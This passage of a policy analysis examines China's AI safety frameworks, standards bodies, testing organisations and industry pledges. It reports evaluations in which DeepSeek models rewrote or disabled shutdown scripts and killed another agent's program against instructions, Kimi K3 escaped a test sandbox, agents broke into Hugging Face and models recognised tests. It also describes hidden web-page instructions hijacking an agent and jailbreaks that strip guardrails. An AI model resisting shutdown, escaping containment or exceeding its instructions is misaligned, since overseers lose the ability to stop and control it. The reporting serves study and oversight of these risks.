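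The advice on loss of control is brief by comparison. This advice comes first in a list of principles for trustworthy AI in an appendix to version 2.0, which recommends a system of human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a system that is already running, but it does not determine who may halt the training or release of a model, which is the subject of the first marker of a safety culture.

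Some of the precautions hardly match the risks. Version 2.0 contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, including the possibility that criminals could use them to train malicious models. The only countermeasure, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying, was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from these models. TC260's version 3.0 sets red lines for people who download and use open-source models, according to the state broadcaster CCTV in an interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces. The framework is voluntary, so the red lines would need other rules to give them legal force.

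Version 3.0 also assigns general responsibilities. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state-media report, companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, while government departments should concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described an evaluation system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by regulators.

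In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said China urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. The centre helped to draft version 3.0, so Wang knew what the framework recommends and publicly acknowledged that regular testing had not caught up with it. Reason's account of a reporting culture depends on this kind of candour, but Wang was admitting a general weakness, which is easier than admitting the failure of a particular company or agency.

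### Innovation, closed models and export controls

The IAEA's nuclear safety group defined safety culture as giving safety overriding priority. In the opening statement of principles in version 3.0, TC260 calls for equal emphasis on development and safety, but then makes promoting AI innovation "the first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence describes preventing and resolving safety risks as the starting point and the goal. Officials could therefore cite it to justify either delaying a dangerous model or releasing it sooner.

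The more specific principles mostly favour flexibility. Under them, regulators should tolerate errors in new technology and use "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can experiment under supervision. Regulators should also act promptly against risks to national security, the public interest and human survival. Sheehan and Singer concluded from version 2.0 and related policies that China gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The opening principles of version 3.0 do not reverse that priority.

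The framework's treatment of closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, may also reflect commercial interests. TC260 criticises their safety mechanisms because the developer alone designs them, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. This criticism suits China's AI industry, which publishes many open-weight models and promotes them partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. The complaint about auditing is serious and would apply in any country, but the complaint about users is less convincing as a concern about frontier risk, because a user who can adjust a safety mechanism can often remove it.

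In the next sentence, however, TC260 warns that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open models, and that a developer cannot repair every copy once a model is in circulation. These are the main objections that foreign critics raise against releasing powerful open-weight models. That a Chinese national framework includes them is good evidence that the drafters did more than defend domestic companies.

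The entry on supply chains reads more like foreign policy. It accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct others' development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It warns that China or other countries could lose access to chips, software, tools and services as a result. The framework does not name the United States, but the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

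A chip shortage is a risk in the sense of *anquan* that English speakers would call economic or national security. It does not make an AI model more likely to deceive its operators, and it could slow the development of dangerous capabilities. Because the framework lists chip shortages alongside models that resist shutdown, almost any part of the state can find its own concerns in the document. That may help the framework win wide support, but it also makes it hard to tell which risks the drafters would prioritize.

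### Xi Jinping on human control

In July 2026, two months before version 3.0 appeared, Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that the authorities should pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, and that AI should "always remain under human control". Intrinsic and derivative risks are also categories in TC260's framework, so the experts' vocabulary had evidently reached the leadership. Xi's speech may in turn have influenced version 3.0, whose principle on loss of control ends by calling for AI to stay under human control at all times.

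The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi repeated the message at the White House on 24 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026), of the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, asks whose control Xi means. Lee argues that the party-state's immediate worry is that the spread of AI could weaken the Party's command over information, data and social order. Chen Yixin's September essay supports this interpretation. Chen began a list of six categories of AI risk with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest.

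The two kinds of control overlap, however. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. The boxes in version 3.0 concern technical control, meaning whether a model stops when told to, stays in its test environment and shows its evaluators what it can do. A government would want these things whatever it planned to use the model for.

In November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further than Xi. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article does not propose slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a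 change of policy.

Official bodies differ in how much weight they give the danger. In an earlier report, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. This account comes from AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that studies AI safety.

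### From frameworks to standards

The frameworks matter most if TC260 turns their recommendations into standards that companies have to meet. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft *AI Safety Standards System*, a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that frontier risks had appeared in plans for technical standards. A few months later, *AI Safety in China* reported that the first national standards on AI security were finished and dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks.

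On 20 March 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety, known as WG9. TC260 itself belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. Until then it had handled AI safety mainly in a group for emerging technologies that also covered quantum computing. AI Safety in China lists the new group's leaders. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that builds models and studies their risks. The four vice-chairs are:

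- Sheng Xiaobao, from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which is the police ministry
- Hou Yuanwei, from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center
- Zhang Zhen, from CNCERT
- Wei Kai, from the MIIT's CAICT

These appointments put frontier-risk research and state security in the same group. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. The vice-chairs come from institutions that mainly work on policing, computer security and industrial policy, so they will have to divide their attention between frontier risk and other concerns. The chair runs a laboratory that builds models, so the group is not independent of AI developers. Concordia AI, whose newsletter is a main source on WG9, has since joined the group.

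On 4 April, TC260 published six priorities for 2026: classifying and grading AI applications, assessing the maturity of organisations' AI security, human-like interactive services, agent safety, safety guardrails, and data security with personal information protection. None of these headings refers specifically to frontier risk. The work on agents and guardrails comes closest, since it could include ways to stop a system that exceeds its instructions.

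Agents had become a higher priority after one called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. In February MIIT warned through one of its databases that some versions carried high security risks. In March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and the Ministry of State Security issued a guide known as the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing the software safely. The agencies responded within weeks, which suggests that they can act quickly on AI safety when a problem is visible and the harm is immediate.

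TC260 then published a 90-page report on agent safety, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report divides an agent's abilities into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across them, with countermeasures. Most of the threats are near-term operational risks, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about losing human control.

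The report also proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. A general security framework for agents comes first. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among agents and the classification of their uses.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Reuters described them as more specific rules developed from the frameworks' principles. Because regulators issued them, companies have more reason to follow them than they would a standards committee's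 documents, but guidelines are normally weaker than the departmental rules that require chatbot providers to file with regulators.

In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice minister of the MIIT, announced that China had formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). That total covers the whole AI sector, so it can give a misleading impression of the work discussed in this section. The table shows the guidelines and the much smaller set of standards that relate to the frameworks.

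| Document | Status | Relevance to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025, on marking AI-generated content | Finished and mandatory | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI | Finished and recommended | No test for weapons, malware, deception or self-replication |
| Joint guidelines on agents | Issued in May 2026 | Human intervention and final decisions, mainly for agents in use |
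| Classification and grading of AI applications | A priority for 2026 | Could count a system's level of intelligence |
| Safety guardrails | A priority for 2026 | Could cover dangerous requests |
| Security framework for agents | In drafting | Could cover limits on autonomy |
| Agent testing, agent interconnection and cooperation among agents | Proposed for the next one to two years | Mostly near-term risks |

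None of the finished standards that Concordia AI and Carnegie's analysts discuss is devoted to frontier risk. Nearly all the relevant work is in the lower half of the table, where it is hard to tell from a title what the final text will require.

### Forecasts of rules, or signals without duties

Sheehan and Singer argue that the frameworks foreshadow technical standards and perhaps regulations. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States would. Their main evidence is that the plan for standards came soon after version 1.0 and that TC260 finished some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, within months. They also infer that version 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese readers, because the CAC released it during its own Cybersecurity Week and China presented a different initiative, on spreading the use of AI, at the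 UN meetings a week later.

Binding rules on frontier risk may well not follow. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding law and was updating the framework annually to maintain its influence. Lee argues that China's frontier-risk specialists have far less institutional authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies. In this view, TC260 can keep adding alarming scenarios to the framework because they impose no obligations.

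The record since 2024 partly supports both sides. The frameworks have been a fairly good guide to which subjects officials would act on next. Version 2.0 recommended that people keep the final decision, and eight months later the agent guidelines gave that authority to users. But the first recommendations to become binding concerned labelling, which fits the state's established interest in controlling content. The grading standard was still only listed as a priority six months after TC260 invited people to draft it.

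The fate of TC260-003 is stronger evidence for the sceptics. TC260 turned that guidance into a national standard, as Sheehan and Singer would expect, but left out the one sentence on frontier risk.

That happened before version 3.0, WG9 and Xi's statement, and the political climate has since changed. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, for which several groups of legal scholars have written drafts. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Anthropic released Mythos, AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but the government was still undecided about it. That description fits the documents better than a firm plan to regulate or an empty gesture would.

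A revised *AI Safety Standards System* would show most clearly whether TC260 intends to write standards for the behaviour in version 3.0's boxes or leave it in a voluntary framework. Such a standard could, for example, test whether a model obeys a shutdown command. When WG9 began work, TC260 had not updated the 2025 plan to reflect version 2.0, and Concordia AI expected a revision to be among the group's first tasks.

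## Who tests Chinese models for dangerous capabilities, and what the tests found

Several Chinese organisations test whether models obey shutdown commands, although no Chinese national standard requires developers to do so. Others test whether models will write attack code or help with dangerous biology. The published results are often unflattering to China's leading developers. None of these organisations is known to have the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The CAC has that power through the filing procedure, but the published tests for filing don't cover weapons or malware.

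### Who pays the testers and what they can see

China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a distributed network of laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and evaluators. Some are much more independent than others.

| Tester | Who pays | Access to models | Published frontier-risk results | Power to stop a release |
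|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | The state, through the MIIT | Open-source models that anyone can download | Yes | None known |
| CNCERT and the police ministry's Third Research Institute | The state | Unclear | Little or nothing | None known, though they may advise regulators |
| Shanghai AI Lab | The state, plus commercial income | Full access to its own models, no known right to see others before release | Yes | Only over its own models |
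| Concordia AI | DeepSeek, for the November 2026 test | Models' programming interfaces (APIs) | Yes | None |
| Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group | Not DeepSeek, whose model it tested | DeepSeek's public API | Yes | None |
| British and American government testers | Their own governments | Models that are already public | Yes | None in China |

The state bodies are close to the companies they might have to test. Gao, in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, reports that Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and other AI companies initiated the committee, whose tasks include "industry self-discipline". Its first chairman was Lu Wei, the vice director of CNCERT, and an assistant director of Shanghai AI Lab became a vice chairman. Shared committees help testers learn how the technology works, but they make it awkward to publish a damaging result about a fellow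 member. The Third Research Institute is further from the industry, but it answers to the police, who have reasons to care more about public order than about how a model behaves in a laboratory.

Shanghai AI Lab has the strongest technical claim to be China's national tester. It trains large models, so its researchers have experience with their internal workings that outsiders using an API can't get. Its OpenCompass system runs hundreds of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on Chinese and foreign models. But Graylin and colleagues point out that the lab is a developer, a government-supported institution, a commercial operation and a potential judge of its competitors. They found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

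### Attack code and network break-ins

In November 2025, CAICT published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as malware. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

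AI Safety in China reports the detailed results, which were poor. When non-experts asked a model to write attack code from a description, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced attacks on the models' defences, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted malicious requests to rewrite code in only 53.7% of cases.

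These figures measure how readily the models produce harmful code, not how often that code would succeed against a defended target. Because CAICT chose open-source models, it probably tested them without the filters that a company can add to its own service. Even so, a ministry's own think tank published evidence that well-known Chinese companies had released models with weak protection against misuse.

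CAICT has so far been open about the risks that already worried the state. The report that accompanied the tests did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed their importance. CAICT also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. According to the report, foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

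At around the same time, Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed a harder cyberattack benchmark, PACEbench. It tests whether a model can break into a realistic network by itself, with several machines, uncertain targets and working defences. The seven models they tested completed some simple tasks with a single vulnerability but did much worse on complex networks. None got past real defences such as a web application firewall, which screens traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

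CAICT's and PACEbench's findings are compatible, because a model can write useful malware for a criminal without being able to carry out the break-in. PACEbench's reassuring results were soon out of date, though. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, well within a year of those results.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under the MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre said existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to support compliance.

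The benchmark will cover six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tools will feed models many unexpected inputs and stress-test them under human supervision. The aims include fewer hallucinations, fewer data leaks and better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

None of the six dimensions is about loss of control or weapons. In a Chinese compliance test, "value alignment" may well mean agreement with official values, rather than making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as it does in international research. According to the notice, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025. If the centre has adopted that standard's list, the benchmark will test more rigorously for the risks that developers already check for filing,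 and it will omit the same frontier risks.

Better resistance to jailbreaks would still help against severe misuse, because a weakness that lets one user extract forbidden political content may let another extract instructions for an attack. The plan is weaker on independence, because the centre is recruiting companies to build a test that the industry will then use to show its own compliance.

### Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

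Shanghai AI Lab has gone much further into frontier risk than the ministry's testers. Its first technical report on the subject, known as F1.0, applied a risk management framework that it had written with Concordia AI. The researchers tested recent models in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that proceeds without human control
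- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The researchers set two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk they consider intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone, and the developer should strengthen precautions and control its deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Every recent model in the report fell into the green or yellow zone.

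The laboratory has since updated the work as F1.5. AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety initiative, lists tests for dishonesty under pressure and for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. It distinguishes a model's ability to copy itself from its tendency to do so. It also recommends repeating evaluations periodically.

This design addresses the authority to stop a project, since a red-zone result would call for suspension. But F1.0 put no model in that zone, so it gave no company a reason to suspend anything. The laboratory also helped choose the lines, and it competes with some of the companies whose models it would have to place in the red zone. Its researchers can recommend that a rival suspend a project, which is useful to a regulator, but the rival is free to ignore them.

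### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests successive models from leading companies in several countries to track whether they are becoming more dangerous. The platform gives each model a separate Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The index combines a model's dangerous capabilities with the safety of its behaviour. If two models have the same knowledge of toxic chemicals, the one that refuses to share it gets the lower index. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families kept low indices in all four areas, which they could do despite being among the most capable models because safe behaviour lowers the index.

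A rise in an index that combines capability and safeguards can be hard to interpret, because models may have become more capable or their safeguards may have become worse. A low score is also less reassuring for an open-weight model, because it depends partly on refusals that users can remove.

The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. Over the preceding year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This "cumulative maximum" can never fall, because a safer new model does not erase an older model's record. It tracks the worst case, which is useful for risks where a single model could do great damage, but it does not show improvements in other models. For example, cyber risk for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined.

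Concordia AI found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss of control had stagnated, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Developers reduce misuse mainly by getting models to refuse harmful requests, but refusals don't stop a model from deceiving its operators when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

Incentives may explain part of this difference in China. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues heard that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Chinese rules have long required developers to train chatbots to refuse some requests, and much of that experience applies to requests about weapons. No rule gives developers similar practice in preventing deception. However, the platform also tests American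 models, so the stagnation is not evidence of a specifically Chinese failing.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In the update that followed, risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with 17% to 50% in the first report, and several models had crossed a key threshold. This could be consistent with the finding about better misuse safeguards if capabilities grew faster than the safeguards did. Some of the increase may also come from changes in tests or scoring, which a new version can bring. That risk rose is more credible than the size of the increase, particularly after a summer in which both American and Chinese models got out of test environments.

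### DeepSeek models and the shutdown tests

In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation, paid for by DeepSeek, of the August version of its V4 Pro model. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that the model resisted shutdown in some tests. The assessment found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without additional guardrails (extra protections around the model), and in 12% with them.

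The same evaluation found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period. The 40% figure is less alarming for now because the model, though it sometimes interfered with a shutdown, could do little to survive one. Later models may gain these abilities and still interfere with shutdowns.

Concordia AI also warned against taking the shutdown results at face value, because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual to pass it, or it may resist shutdown more than usual because it treats the shutdown as an obstacle in an artificial puzzle.

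Fangcun AI had found similar behaviour a month earlier in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Its researchers ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent based on the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

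The fall suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no settled aim of staying switched on. Fangcun's researchers agreed, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". An operator could therefore prevent most of the problem with one sentence of instructions, but an emergency stop is unreliable if it depends on someone remembering to include that sentence. Explicit instructions also did not always work. In one long task, the model shut down another agent's program to free up memory, although the researchers had told it not to interfere.

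Two Chinese groups, only one of them funded by DeepSeek, reported the same kind of failure. That matters more than the near match between 39% and 40%, which is probably a coincidence, since the groups tested different models and may have used different scenarios. Fangcun and Concordia AI both worried that models may recognise tests, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

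DeepSeek's models also did well in some respects. Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash was safer than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Concordia AI judged the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. It compared the model with Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and placed its dangerous capabilities below the strongest open and closed models in all five areas of the evaluation:

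- Cyberattacks. The model can help people find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- Biology. It exceeds human baselines on selected benchmarks and may help users solve problems in laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses.
- Chemistry. It has substantial knowledge but falls short of the best models tested.
- Manipulation. Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids persuading people on harmful topics more often than before, though still clearly less often than the other models.
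- Loss of control. It has the limited abilities and the shutdown problem already described.

### Open weights and removable guardrails

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so many people will use it without DeepSeek's guardrails. In Concordia AI's tests, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Guardrails improved its resistance to attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when it had guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

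Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Because the American and Beijing groups have different funders and face different political pressures, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

The results with guardrails are the relevant ones for assessing DeepSeek's own service, since a test of the downloaded model would exaggerate that service's risk. The results without guardrails are more useful for judging what a skilled criminal could do, but even they may understate the risk, because Concordia AI tested entirely through an API. It could not alter the model's parameters, which an attacker with a downloaded copy can do.

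Strict refusals can also hinder defensive security work. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models with tighter restrictions had been less useful for the work, The Straits Times reports. A benchmark that rewards refusal would presumably have scored those American models higher. This doesn't excuse a model that writes malware for non-experts, but a high refusal rate is an imperfect measure of how safe a model makes the world.

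### Foreign government tests of Kimi and DeepSeek

In August 2026, the British AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 had bypassed its test environment, or sandbox. Moonshot had already released the model to the public, shortly before the July conference in Shanghai. The finding is among the most direct evidence about loss of control in a Chinese model because it concerns the model's actions rather than its answers to questions about risk.

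This result is weaker evidence of how Kimi K3 compares with other models, because whether a model gets out of a sandbox depends partly on how strong the sandbox is. A weaker model in a weaker sandbox might have done the same. The behaviour is also not unique to Chinese developers' models, since OpenAI's agents had escaped a month earlier.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Based on benchmarks comparing the best public American and Chinese models, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. Although this result concerns ability rather than safety, it could help people who prepare for accidents. If dangerous skills develop at about the same pace as general ability, they will tend to appear in American models first, which would give Chinese developers and regulators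 some warning.

Foreign testers have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US government, which restricts chip exports to China and would benefit from showing that Chinese models lag behind or are unsafe. British officials have less at stake in the rivalry, but they work closely with American ones. A sceptical Chinese reader could fairly ask to see the methods before accepting either result. There is less reason to suspect the Kimi K3 finding than there would have been a year earlier, because TC260's own framework now describes the same kind of escape as a real problem.

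Domestic testers face a different pressure. Concordia AI works in Beijing, belongs to TC260's AI safety working group and has developers as clients. It would struggle to continue its work without the goodwill of officials. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and a national champion, so a harsh report on its models could offend officials as well as the company. DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings, and the two sides fixed the fee in advance regardless of the outcome. These terms protect the findings well against a client who wants a better result, but a tester could still be cautious about which subjects it studies.

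The published findings show little sign of such caution about frontier risk. Concordia AI reported that a paying client's model interfered with shutdown 40% of the time, and Fangcun published its results without cooperation from the company whose model it tested. But Reuters called Fangcun's report "an unusual public assessment" of a Chinese model by a Chinese group, and outsiders cannot count the evaluations that developers declined to commission or testers decided not to publish.

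### Testing before release

Most of these results came too late to affect a launch. Concordia AI published its findings on DeepSeek's August model in late November. Fangcun had results within two weeks of V4.1 Flash's release on 17 October. But by Fangcun's account, V4.1 Flash was already the most-used model on OpenRouter in its first week, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

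Tests done after release can still improve the next version, and DeepSeek's models became safer between April and October. But nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a warning is far more useful before release than three months later.

In a more promising case, Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan. The company could therefore act on any problems found while it still controlled every copy. The choice was still Tencent's, as it is for other developers. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards allow companies to commission outside assessments, but that China has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates.

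Developers also need resources for testing. Several of the people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because companies short of computing power have less of it for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they also in effect conceded that companies cut back on safety tests when computing power is scarce, which is the opposite of what the IAEA's group meant by overriding priority.

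Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the law to give the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou would attach strict conditions to prevent abuse. Officials could probably stop a model without such a law, given how quickly the CAC removed DiDi's apps from Chinese stores. But no published rule specifies which test results on shutdown, deception or weapons would make officials act.

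## The safety pledges of 2024 and 2025 and how far signatories kept them

Three Chinese companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Signatories promise to set their own limits on severe risks and to withhold any model whose risks they cannot keep within those limits. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024.

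*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025. Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which began three days later, so these companies had almost no time to do so.

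The first 17 signatories of the AIIA pledge included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, as well as all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had joined by July 2025. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 later got around a British test environment, was not among these 22.

### The two texts compared

The table compares the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

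| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models at or beyond the current frontier | AI models in general, with extra testing for large ones |
| Responsibility inside the company | Assign roles and sufficient resources | Name a person responsible for safety and set up specialised teams |
| Risk limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
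| If a model exceeds the limits | Do not develop or deploy it unless precautions can bring the risk back below them | No equivalent |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before each release or update, with an emphasis on uses such as education, healthcare, finance and law |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Guard against data poisoning, encrypt business data, test infrastructure and plan for emergencies |
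| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit, and public information on how the company carries it out | Safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks, with no deadline |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" |

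Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording in the Seoul and AIIA commitments, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The two are similar on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. But the AIIA text does not commit developers to publish risk thresholds or to withhold a model whose risks cannot be reduced, the two promises that would constrain them most.

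The AIIA's "baselines" are a poor substitute for thresholds. The Chinese phrase means baselines that fit "actual needs" (实际需求), and each company decides what those needs are. A company could set a maximum rate of forbidden answers, for example, but no limit on help with weapons or resistance to shutdown. It also does not have to publish its baselines.

The AIIA pledge includes no promise to withhold a model, which bears on the first marker of a safety culture, the authority to stop a project. Signatories must test a model before release and have procedures for dealing with risks. If the tests reveal a serious danger that those procedures cannot remove, the company can still release the model without breaking the pledge.

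The Seoul commitments also leave companies plenty of freedom. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from others, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may keep sensitive commercial information out of its public reports and change its approach later if it explains why. Neither pledge sets a penalty for companies that break it.

The AIIA text is stronger on open-source releases. It also asks signatories to study "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents and robots, which is the closest it comes to addressing loss of control.

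Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive in China when the government, after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID pandemic, wanted to show that it welcomed AI. He also argues that the AIIA pledge carries extra weight because the MIIT guides the alliance. Recommendations and an industry pledge from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 later became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If regulators use the 2024 pledge in the same way, they will be starting from a text that sets no thresholds.

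### The disclosures of July 2025

Signing a pledge shows only that a company was willing to make a promise. A disclosure is the company's own account of what it has done. A practice is verified when an outsider has checked it, which for red-teaming would mean examining the test records or repeating the tests.

In March 2025 CAICT began collecting accounts of how companies were carrying out the AIIA commitments, and it published the results on a website that July. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT counted 43 practices from 18 companies, covering all six commitments. The practices concern matters such as the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

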